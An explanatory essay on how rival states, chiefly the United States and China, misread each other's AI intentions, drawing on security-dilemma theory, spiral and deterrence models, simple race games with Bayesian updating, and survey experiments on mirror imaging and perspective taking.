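# How Competing States Misread Each Other's AI Goals

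## Why a rival's intentions are hard to read

Governments competing over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge what their rivals want from it, usually from evidence that fits more than one answer. A new data centre, for example, may serve hospitals, an army or both. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem since the start of the nuclear age, mostly in relation to fleets and missiles, and have explained how two governments can come to fear each other even when neither planned an attack.

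The United States and China are the main case because they lead in AI and both hold nuclear weapons, so a misjudgement between them could do exceptional harm. Their intentions are also disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that belief in a race with China has taken hold in the United States, but they doubt that China is racing.

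### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz (1950) named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them, a condition scholars call anarchy. Even if no group wants conquest, each fears attack or domination and gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to fear them.

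*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) develops the security dilemma into a theory of when states can cooperate. The dilemma arises when the means one state uses to protect itself make other states less secure. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbors, but a navy that protects one state can threaten others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, British leaders objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, reasoned that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany built its navy against Britain, but he argued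 that the British often overlooked what every German planner knew, that German trade and colonies were vulnerable to the British fleet whatever British leaders intended.

### The two conditions that make it severe

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state differ from those that let it attack. A line of forts can't be used to invade a neighbour, for example, but tanks can be used for both defence and attack. The second is the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own.

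The balance between offense and defense affects arms races in peacetime and the temptation to strike first in a crisis. If a defender can offset each dollar of the attacker's spending with less than a dollar, every reaction is smaller than the increase that provoked it, and the arms race dies down. In a crisis, a frightened government that expects the first blow to decide the war has reason to attack a rival it would otherwise have left alone.

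Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can probably be secure at once |
| **The postures differ** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

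Robert Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, in which offensive and defensive postures look alike and offence is stronger. He thought that most of history has resembled a less dangerous case, in which postures look alike but defence is stronger.

Later scholars have qualified this view. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states' welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, falls as offence gains ground, and recovers somewhat when the offensive advantage becomes very large. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, doubts that a defensive advantage helps governments to read each other. When defence has the advantage, every state buys defensive forces, so buying them reveals little about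 a state's motives and only large concessions can show that it is peaceful. In Montgomery's account, a state can show peaceful motives without endangering itself only if offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage.

### How far AI meets them

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. AI is dual-use, with civilian and military applications that are often functionally identical. To distinguish them, an inspector would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think leading states and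 companies could make military systems distinguishable by agreeing to give them verifiable watermarks or separate hardware.

AI capabilities are also hard to measure. In 1922 Japan could agree to keep a navy three-fifths the size of the American one because both sides could count ships. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", and tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. Two governments may therefore look at the same systems, disagree about who is ahead, and enter a confrontation each expecting to win. Jervis believed that when weapons themselves reveal little about a state's intentions, its level of arms spending is still important evidence. AI spending is weaker evidence, because companies build most of the leading systems and spend the money largely to win customers. A jump in investment may have no military significance, or may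 have military significance that the investors did not intend.

Whether AI favours the attacker is less settled, and much depends on how capable AI becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans, and many writers also require some ability to act autonomously. A few researchers say AGI already exists. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

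Some writers believe that the first state to develop AI that can do AI research would gain a lasting advantage. Each generation of systems would help design the next, and better software, better chips and faster chip production would reinforce one another in a process called an intelligence explosion. Because AI systems can copy themselves, the leader's artificial researchers might soon outnumber human ones. A small initial lead could then become enormous. The leader might use it to find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent and let the leader dictate terms.

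Sceptics dispute several steps in this argument. New ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, which take time, and spies could carry the leader's secrets to the other side. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that AGI might bring huge economic and conventional military advantages but denies that it would end nuclear deterrence. Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and isolated networks. Rendall and colleagues add that the winner might lose control of its AI, leaving no government with the advantage.

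If Fearon is right, AI leaves the nuclear powers roughly where Jervis placed them in 1978, when he argued that each side's ability to retaliate after any attack has much the same effect as a strong defensive advantage. But leaders act on what they believe about the balance between offence and defence. Before 1914, most European decision-makers expected a short war that the attacker would win, and planned accordingly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming superiority. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller likewise argues that fear of a rival acquiring a disarming strike through AGI could prompt an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. AI therefore almost fully meets the condition that offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. It also meets the condition that offence has the advantage, at least in the minds of those who expect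 the first state to reach AGI to take everything.

### Capability, intent and whose intent

What a state intends to do is harder to judge than what it could do. AI makes capabilities hard to measure, but intentions leave only indirect traces. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) warned that intentions may be impossible to establish even after the event, with every record open. Historians still cannot say for certain whether the British read Germany correctly before 1914. British officials frequently discussed asking Hitler about his intentions, and the United States did ask Stalin about his shortly after the Second World War. Reading a rival's private telegrams would be better, but a rival who knew of the access could use it to deceive.

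Intentions also change. A government may sincerely want peace, but, as Jervis pointed out, it cannot bind its successors. An accurate reading of a rival's intentions therefore stays accurate only for a time, while the capabilities the rival builds in the meantime remain.

Observers can also confuse a rival's motives with its circumstances. A state that rushes to buy advanced chips may be ambitious, or may only fear that an export ban is coming. Jervis noticed that when another state behaves in unwelcome ways, leaders usually decide that they misread its motives and seldom that they misread its situation, though he suspected that misreading the situation might be the more common mistake. When evidence is lacking, analysts can also assume that the rival reasons as they do, an error called mirror imaging.

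Speaking of a state's intent is also a simplification, because its leaders may disagree. When Japan's civilian leaders accepted a limit of seven Japanese light warships to every ten American ones in 1930, their own admirals objected strongly. A foreign observer would have seen different intentions in the cabinet and the naval staff. AI also involves companies, whose aims, such as sales, investment and prestige, overlap only partly with those of their governments. In the United States, President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for measures that slow geopolitical rivals. Yet Washington has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues interpret as a sign that the American government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A Chinese analyst who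 mistook a company chief's speech for national policy would miss this inconsistency. An American analyst can make the same mistake about a Chinese laboratory, especially since what Beijing wants from AI is disputed.

### Two opposite errors

A government can mistake a frightened state for an aggressor, or the reverse. Jervis built a model of conflict around each mistake in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares the two models.

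In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry, and more belligerent. The government concludes that the first punishment was too mild and adds to it, and two states with minor differences can end up at war. The process continues because governments fail to see themselves as threats. In 1949, when the Senate was considering the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt.

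In 1950 American troops advanced towards the Yalu, the river between Korea and China. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders blamed unremitting hostility. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* explains that they had failed to see that China considered it vital to keep American forces away from the river.

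In the deterrence model, by contrast, a government makes concessions to calm a rival it believes to be insecure. The rival infers that its threats worked and asks for more. When the government then stands firm, the rival does not believe it, moves too far and triggers a war. Britain's treatment of Hitler is the standard example. Many British leaders thought the First World War was a mistake that skilful conciliation could have prevented, so they were ready to believe that Hitler wanted only to settle limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judged that their policy, which would have suited a Germany content with its borders, "helped destroy Europe" when applied to Hitler's Germany. He saw that this was uncomfortable for his own theory, because the better leaders understand the security dilemma, the more likely they are to treat an aggressor as though it were merely afraid. Had Britain and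 France understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, when the military balance favoured them.

Conciliation ends a spiral but encourages an aggressor, while firmness deters an aggressor but worsens a spiral. Jervis therefore thought that supporters of the two models disagreed mostly about a particular rival's intentions. The handout from MIT OpenCourseWare offers some tests that help a little. Firmness is safest towards a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state will read any concession as weakness. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, and when what it asks for would add to its power to demand more. Advanced chips would add to that power, which is one reason arguments about exporting them are so heated.

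Jervis thought that governments exaggerate hostility more often than they underrate it. Leaders want to think well of themselves, and threats are more dramatic than restraint. The Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West. Jervis acknowledged that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations, so nobody knows how often governments read each other correctly. Even if governments do tend towards alarm, any particular alarm may still be justified.

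### Races without a misreading

Hostility can also grow because interests really conflict. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis argued that their exchange of threats mostly revealed an incompatibility that already existed, and was not the spiral it resembles. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that Britain and France blundered into it over a trivial dispute, while Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the beginning.

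Van Evera describes a case in which a government knows that its defensive measures will threaten a rival, expects the rival to respond, and goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. Neither government has misread the other, so better intelligence would not help. An AI race could take this form if both governments believed that falling behind would leave them defenceless. It could also be a plain contest for sole control of superintelligence, if each government wanted that control and knew that the other did too.

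## How one misread signal can start a race

Other races do begin with a misreading, which can be small. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. It has two kinds of state. A racer speeds up its AI programme whatever its rival does. A restrainer prefers that both sides hold back, but speeds up if it expects its rival to. Each state knows its own kind but has to guess its rival's.

### The restrainer's choice

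A restrainer values the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

A state that favors restraint does best when its rival also holds back. Racing alone would give it a lead, but it would rather avoid the expense and danger. Its worst outcome is to hold back alone, because the rival may gain a lead that nobody can reverse.

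Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is at least as good when 3q ≥ 1 + q, or q ≥ 0.5. A restrainer therefore holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Two restrainers can still end up racing. If each expects the other to race, each does better by racing, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) study a general form of this game and show that the bad outcome remains possible however much the two sides trust each other's motives. They also show that trust has to be mutual. If State A thinks State B is probably a racer, A will race. Even if B is certain that A is a restrainer, B will race too if it knows about A's fear, because it expects A to race.

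### Two readings of the same data centres

Suppose A gives a 30% chance that B is a racer, and then sees B build many data centres. A can use Bayes' rule to revise its estimate by comparing how often a racer would do this with how often a restrainer would. Assume a racer would build with probability 0.9 and a restrainer with probability 0.6, since banks, hospitals and software companies need data centres too. Of 100 states like B, 30 would be racers, of which 27 would build, and 70 would be restrainers, of which 42 would build. Of the 69 builders, 27 are racers, so A's belief that B is a racer rises from 30% to 39%. A still thinks B will probably hold back, and it restrains.

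Now suppose A wrongly thinks a restrainer would build with probability 0.2. A would then expect only 14 of the 70 restrainers to build, so 27 of the 41 builders would be racers. A's belief that it faces a racer rises to 66%, and A races.

B did the same thing in both cases. A counted the data centres and did the arithmetic correctly. Its only mistake was to underestimate how likely a peaceful state would be to act as B did, and a smaller mistake would have been enough to start a race. A races whenever it puts that probability below about 0.39, and the true figure is 0.6. If A's initial suspicion of B had been above 40%, the correct figure would have raised it past one half, and A would have raced without making any mistake.

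B is a restrainer, and it also gives a 30% chance that its rival is a racer. It sees A accelerate, and thinks a racer would do this with probability 0.95. If B regards its own data centres as obviously harmless, it may see little reason for a restrainer to accelerate and put that probability at 0.1. B then raises its estimate of the chance that A is a racer to 80%. B races, and A takes this as proof that it was right about the data centres. Both states acted out of fear, but each now has strong evidence that the other is hostile.

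If B understands that its build-out frightened A, it may think a restrainer in A's position would accelerate with 80% probability. The same event then raises B's belief only to 34%.

A's acceleration is still dangerous under this second reading, because a frightened state can also take a decisive lead or lose control of its own systems. If A keeps racing, B gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, whatever A's motive. But reassurance is now worth trying. Suppose B visibly holds back and, if A is a restrainer, there is a probability r that it understands the gesture and slows down. B's expected payoff from holding back is then 3 × 0.66 × r, or about 2r, compared with a certain 1 from racing. The gesture is worth making if it has slightly better than an even chance of being understood. If B were instead 80% sure that A was not a restrainer, it could expect no more than 0.6 from holding back,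 even if a restrainer were certain to understand, so it would race.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply similar reasoning to governments that fear American AI. Such a government may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Where those doubts exist, reassurance only has to keep fear below the level at which the government would choose a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The game assumes that a state's kind does not change, however, and Patell and Guest warn that leaders may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

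### Races between states that read each other correctly

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race in which neither country misreads the other. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives W and the loser receives L. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents catastrophes such as an uncontrolled AGI or a war between great powers.

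If one country accelerates and its rival does not, the first country's expected prize rises by (0.5 − x)(W − L). When this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When c is larger than the gain, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries face a coordination problem.

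For example, let W be 10, L be 4 and x be 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. A country's expected results with a small and a large shared cost are:

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 4 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 4.2 | 2.2 |

With a cost of 1, accelerating is always better, so the two governments would race even if they knew each other's intentions. With a cost of 3, a country ranks the outcomes in the same order as a restrainer does, and its best choice again depends on what it believes about its rival. It should keep to the baseline if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do so, because the gain of 1.8 divided by the cost of 3 is 0.6.

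Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and assess it in the same way, which they list as a limitation of their model. This is a large assumption because AI is hard to measure. One government might put the cost at 1 and the other at 3, making the first a racer and the second a restrainer. Or both might put it at 3 while each suspects the other of putting it at 1. This second case is the misreading described above, and the RAND model cannot represent it.

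In a longer version of the RAND game, AGI arrives at random in one of many rounds. In this version, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because ordinary returns from AI matter more and each country has time to punish the other for abandoning restraint. By the same logic, restraint becomes harder as governments come to think AGI is close.

In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), countries deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss from doing so, because they expect to lose more by coming second. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to help in this model because a promise to pause does not change the payoffs.

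Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dangers of a race to superintelligence change the payoffs. Because such a race risks war, loss of control and concentration of power, they think rational states would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expected others to. They illustrate this with payoffs like the restrainer's, except that mutual restraint is worth 10. This lowers the cutoff from one half to one in nine, so State A, though 66% sure that B was a racer, would still hold back.

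In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one ahead of the other, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they think losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough, and both race if they think the harm would be small, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, either the states face a trust problem like the restrainers', or the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the harm they perceive, which may differ from the real harm, but they plot a single value for both states, so their model shares part of the RAND model's weakness.

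Even when a state fears catastrophe, its estimate of what a rival will do can determine whether it races. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous. If the government cares only about survival, it will build, but it would have held back had it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more generally in *Against racing to AGI* that the case for racing assumes a rival who is racing or soon will be, so the urgency disappears if China is not planning to build AGI quickly.

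### How rational states can escape

Many accounts of spirals blame psychological bias. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, a 1997 paper by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, models what happens without it. States in the model are either greedy or concerned only with security, and each gathers some unreliable intelligence about the other. Security seekers become trusting if they receive good news and fearful if they receive bad news. Each state is therefore unsure of its rival's aims and of what its rival believes about its own aims.

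Greedy states and fearful security seekers build weapons, while trusting security seekers may refrain. Building is therefore evidence of greed, and it should make a rational rival more suspicious. State A's increase from 30% to 39% is an example. Refraining is also evidence, and it can lower suspicion. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which an arms race or war would be very damaging, are especially likely to refrain in order to show that they are peaceful. The concession has to carry a moderate risk. If it carries no risk, an aggressive state will copy it, and if it carries too much, a peaceful state cannot accept it. Such concessions are known as costly signals, and researchers have since tested them in laboratory experiments.

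Kydd's later work, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise, includes a two-round game of reassurance. Suppose that restrainers hold back in the first round and then respond to what they saw. A restrainer that holds back first gets 3 in each round against another restrainer, or 0 and then 1 against a racer. If it races first, another restrainer takes it for a racer and races in return, so it gets 2 and then 1. If it races against a racer, it gets 1 in each round. Holding back first is the better choice as long as the chance of facing a racer is no more than 75%, compared with 50% in the single-round game. State A, which puts that chance at 66%, would now hold back in the first round, because even if it loses by doing so, it can use what it learns about B in the second.

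This escape works only if three conditions hold. First, a racer must not be able to profit from pretending to be peaceful. If a racer values racing alone at 3, mutual restraint at 2 and mutual racing at 1, then against a restrainer it would get 2 and then 3 by feigning peace for a round, but 3 and then 1 by racing at once, so it would pretend. Second, there must be another round. If the first state to reach superintelligence gains lasting control, a government that loses the first round cannot use what it learned. Third, the states must know how a peaceful state behaves. Kydd's states do, but A in the data-centre example does not, and more evidence of the same kind makes its error worse. A second, independent wave of building would raise A's belief from 66% to 90%. If A had used the correct figure of 0.6, its belief after two waves would have been 49%, just low enough for it to keep holding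 back.

Kydd concluded that tragic conflicts, in which both states wanted only security, are probably a small share of all conflicts, and that this share shrinks as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for a single encounter but dispute it for a long relationship in which each side sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. If both sides can see when a mistake has happened, two peaceful states eventually learn each other's nature and cooperate. If only the side that made the mistake sees the hostile signal, the other doesn't know its move was misread. One error can then start a long conflict, which may become permanent or keep returning. The share of tragic conflicts can stay substantial even when such errors are very rare.

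B's two readings of A's acceleration differ in the same way. At 34%, B knows how its data centres looked from A's side, and at 80% it does not. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Most Americans thought it consistent with the existing arrangement, while China saw a significant escalation. Their result, however, depends on the strong assumption that each state cares only about the present round. Kydd's states escape because they are willing to accept a loss now to earn trust later, which a state that cares only about the present round would never do.

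### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Misreading can start a race, but whether governments would be safer if they knew more about each other depends on what they learn, according to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also feel some degree of enmity, where 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and 0 means a team does not care who wins.

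For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because both then take full precautions. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, so a careless team wins only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. This can raise the risk because close contests are more common than contests between two weak teams. But public knowledge can also lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, so that skimping on safety matters more than skill, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

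In the model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this assumption with a contest in which luck plays a part. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, neither side gains much by cutting corners, because the weaker state may win anyway.

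This largely reverses the earlier warning. Two states that know each other's capabilities can learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. When enmity is high, the second effect is stronger only if decisiveness is also high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge became more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness passed 6. Complete ignorance was always at least as safe as private knowledge. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, as it could if both countries were testing powerful AI systems.

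For AI, the practical question is thus how decisive governments believe the race to be. Those that expect an intelligence explosion believe a small lead will settle everything, and for them a published measure of progress could be dangerous. Those that expect AI to spread slowly through the economy have more to gain from openness. Neither group can measure decisiveness directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states' expressions of certainty are a rough guide, and illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government greatly expanded its programme, which took 0.4% of national output in 1944.

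Both models are about uncertainty over capability. The states in them all want to win, and they know how hostile the other side is. In the data-centre example, A is unsure of B's aims, and learning about them could lead A to hold back. But the same evidence often bears on both aims and capability. A satellite photograph of a data centre could reassure A about what B wants and alarm it about how close behind B is.

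Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their account with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |
| **Capabilities private** | South African bomb: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |

The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 fits this pattern well. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but after Sputnik he pushed it forward. One test failed in December, and an American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and accept help with civilian nuclear technology instead of racing.

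South Africa is a weaker case because it was not competing with either superpower to be first. It built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match it, but we can infer little from its example about what would happen if the United States or China hid a comparable lead in AI.

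## Mirror imaging and the limits of taking the rival's view

In the data-centre example, State A raced because it estimated a 0.2 chance that a peaceful rival would build, when the true chance was 0.6. Real governments have no list of such probabilities, so their analysts must estimate how a peaceful rival would behave, often from little evidence, and they know their own government best.

### Mirror imaging

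Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, described mirror imaging in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* as an error in which analysts who know too little about the other side assume that it will act as their own country would in the same circumstances. Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but he thought the habit dangerous because foreign leaders often see their national interests quite differently from the way Americans see them.

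A's mistake could have happened this way. Its analysts do not know how many data centres a peaceful B would want, so they ask how many A would build in B's place if it meant no harm. They decide that A would build far fewer, and settle on 0.2. They combine that guess with the observed facts and calculate a 66% probability that B is a racer. Nothing in the result shows that one input describes A rather than B, so the analysts are as confident as if they had real evidence.

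Suppose they had instead let the chance that a peaceful B would build range from 0.1 to 0.9. A's belief that B is a racer would then range from 79% down to 30%. If all values from 0.1 to 0.9 are equally likely, their average is 0.5, which puts A's belief at 44%, and A holds back.

Mirror imaging can also make a rival look safer than it is. If A would build data centres just as readily for peaceful reasons as for hostile ones, its analysts would assume the same of B and put the chance that a peaceful B would build them at 0.9, the same as for a racer. They would then learn nothing from B's data centres, and their estimate that B is racing would stay at 30% even if it were. Scholars dispute whether American analysts project their own interest in AGI onto China.

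### Mirror-image perceptions

Mirror imaging is different from the similarly named "mirror image" problem, in which rivals hold similar distorted views of each other. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, recounts how the social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that Russians had a distorted picture of Americans, "curiously similar to our view of them". Each nation saw the other's actions as aggressive, and Bronfenbrenner warned that such views could be self-fulfilling. Abbe sees the same pattern today, with Washington and Beijing each describing the other as expansionist and escalatory.

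Abbe also calls this mirror imaging, but it is nearly the opposite of what Heuer described, which was an analyst assuming that a rival thinks as the analyst's own country does. Rivals with mirror-image perceptions each assume that the other is different and worse.

Until 2020 the US Army taught a technique called the "four ways of seeing" at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in a course on thinking like an adversary. Students wrote down how each side saw itself and how it saw the other. For two states with mirror-image perceptions, the result looks like this:

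| | Its picture of A | Its picture of B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Peaceful, and obviously so | Hostile |
| **B** | Hostile | Peaceful, and obviously so |

Mirror imaging helps keep these pictures in place because each side assumes that the other sees it as favourably as it sees itself. The other's fear therefore looks like a pretence. Acheson reasoned this way about the NATO treaty, as did State B about its data centres.

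Two rivals may hold matching pictures of each other even when one picture is correct, as when an aggressor accuses its victim of aggression. Bronfenbrenner's finding gives each side a reason to check its picture, but it can't show which side, if either, is right.

### Stereotyping

An analyst wary of mirror imaging may make the opposite error and treat the rival as wholly unlike the analyst's own country. In psychology, projection means using one's own thoughts as a guide to someone else's, and stereotyping means relying on beliefs about that person's group. Which one people use depends partly on how similar the other person seems. In one experiment that Abbe describes, American adults wanted military activity in the South China Sea to wind down, but generally thought that Chinese citizens wanted China to escalate. Participants who felt they had much in common with Chinese people tended to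 assume that Chinese people shared their preferences, while those who felt they had little in common were more likely to see them as competitive and eager to dominate.

Projection was sometimes the more accurate method. Researchers found that American and British students overestimated how far Chinese students put the group before the individual. The Western and Chinese students' values were quite similar. American adults judged Chinese values more accurately after researchers prompted them to think about what they shared with a Chinese student. An analyst who never used the home country as a guide would therefore discard some good evidence as well as bad.

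Officials also stereotype. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,852 American foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public in seven paired surveys between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because they stereotyped it, not because they projected their own views onto it. The study covers only how Americans judge other Americans. They may find Beijing's aims harder to judge, since few Americans speak Chinese and nobody publishes opinion polls of the Chinese leadership.

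Stereotyping can also mean assuming that everyone in a large group has the same motive. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American-led authorities assumed that senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party were all true believers and purged them, which made it much harder to build a stable state. Abbe warns against making the same mistake about Chinese soldiers, some of whom may join the Communist Party mainly to advance their careers.

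Much of Abbe's monograph is about general differences between cultures, which Abbe defends as a better starting point than projection. The evidence for those differences is uneven. In one test, participants moved objects in a grid on instructions from a partner who could see only some of the objects. Of the Americans, 65% moved a wrong object or had to ask which one the partner meant, while only one Chinese participant did. But British and Taiwanese participants made similar errors in a similar test, and a comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve mental tasks found very few differences. Abbe concludes that Chinese observers may have a slight advantage in understanding other people's points of view, but any such advantage did not help them read the United States in the experiments described below.

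### Experiments on taking the rival's view

Writers on the security dilemma often recommend perspective taking, or deliberately trying to see the situation as the rival sees it, which seems the natural remedy for both projection and stereotyping. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested it in a 2016 survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States. Respondents read about confrontations in the South China Sea and near Hawaii. In both countries, they attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones, and Chinese respondents had a much more negative view of American intentions than Americans had of Chinese ones.

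Some respondents had to consider the other side's view before answering. Americans who did so became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. Chinese respondents became more willing to escalate after the United States had backed down, because they took its restraint for weakness. In the deterrence model, aggressors respond to concessions this way, yet these respondents believed their own country was only defending itself. Perspective taking apparently strengthened whatever each group already believed about the other. Because American opinion of China worsened after 2016, Abbe suspects Americans might now respond more as the Chinese did. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024, and opinion has since softened a little.

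Other studies have found mixed results. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyses survey and experimental data from both countries, reports that perspective taking reduces support for escalation. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more reliably, especially among people who saw the other side as hostile. This average reduction could hide opposite effects in different groups. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, found that perspective taking made Americans more cooperative towards other countries, but only those with certain party loyalties.

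Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested more direct reminders. In parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023, they prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma: offensive forces may be distinguishable from defensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both states have nuclear weapons, and each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat. The last one nearly summarizes the spiral model, so teaching people the theory may do little to free them from the spiral.

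Abbe explains such results with a "perspective paradox," in which competition makes an accurate view of the rival more valuable but also strengthens the biases that distort it. In an experiment in China's Zhejiang province, people who took their partner's perspective sent the partner more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In another study, perspective takers in a competitive setting became more willing to lie because they expected the other person to pursue personal gain.

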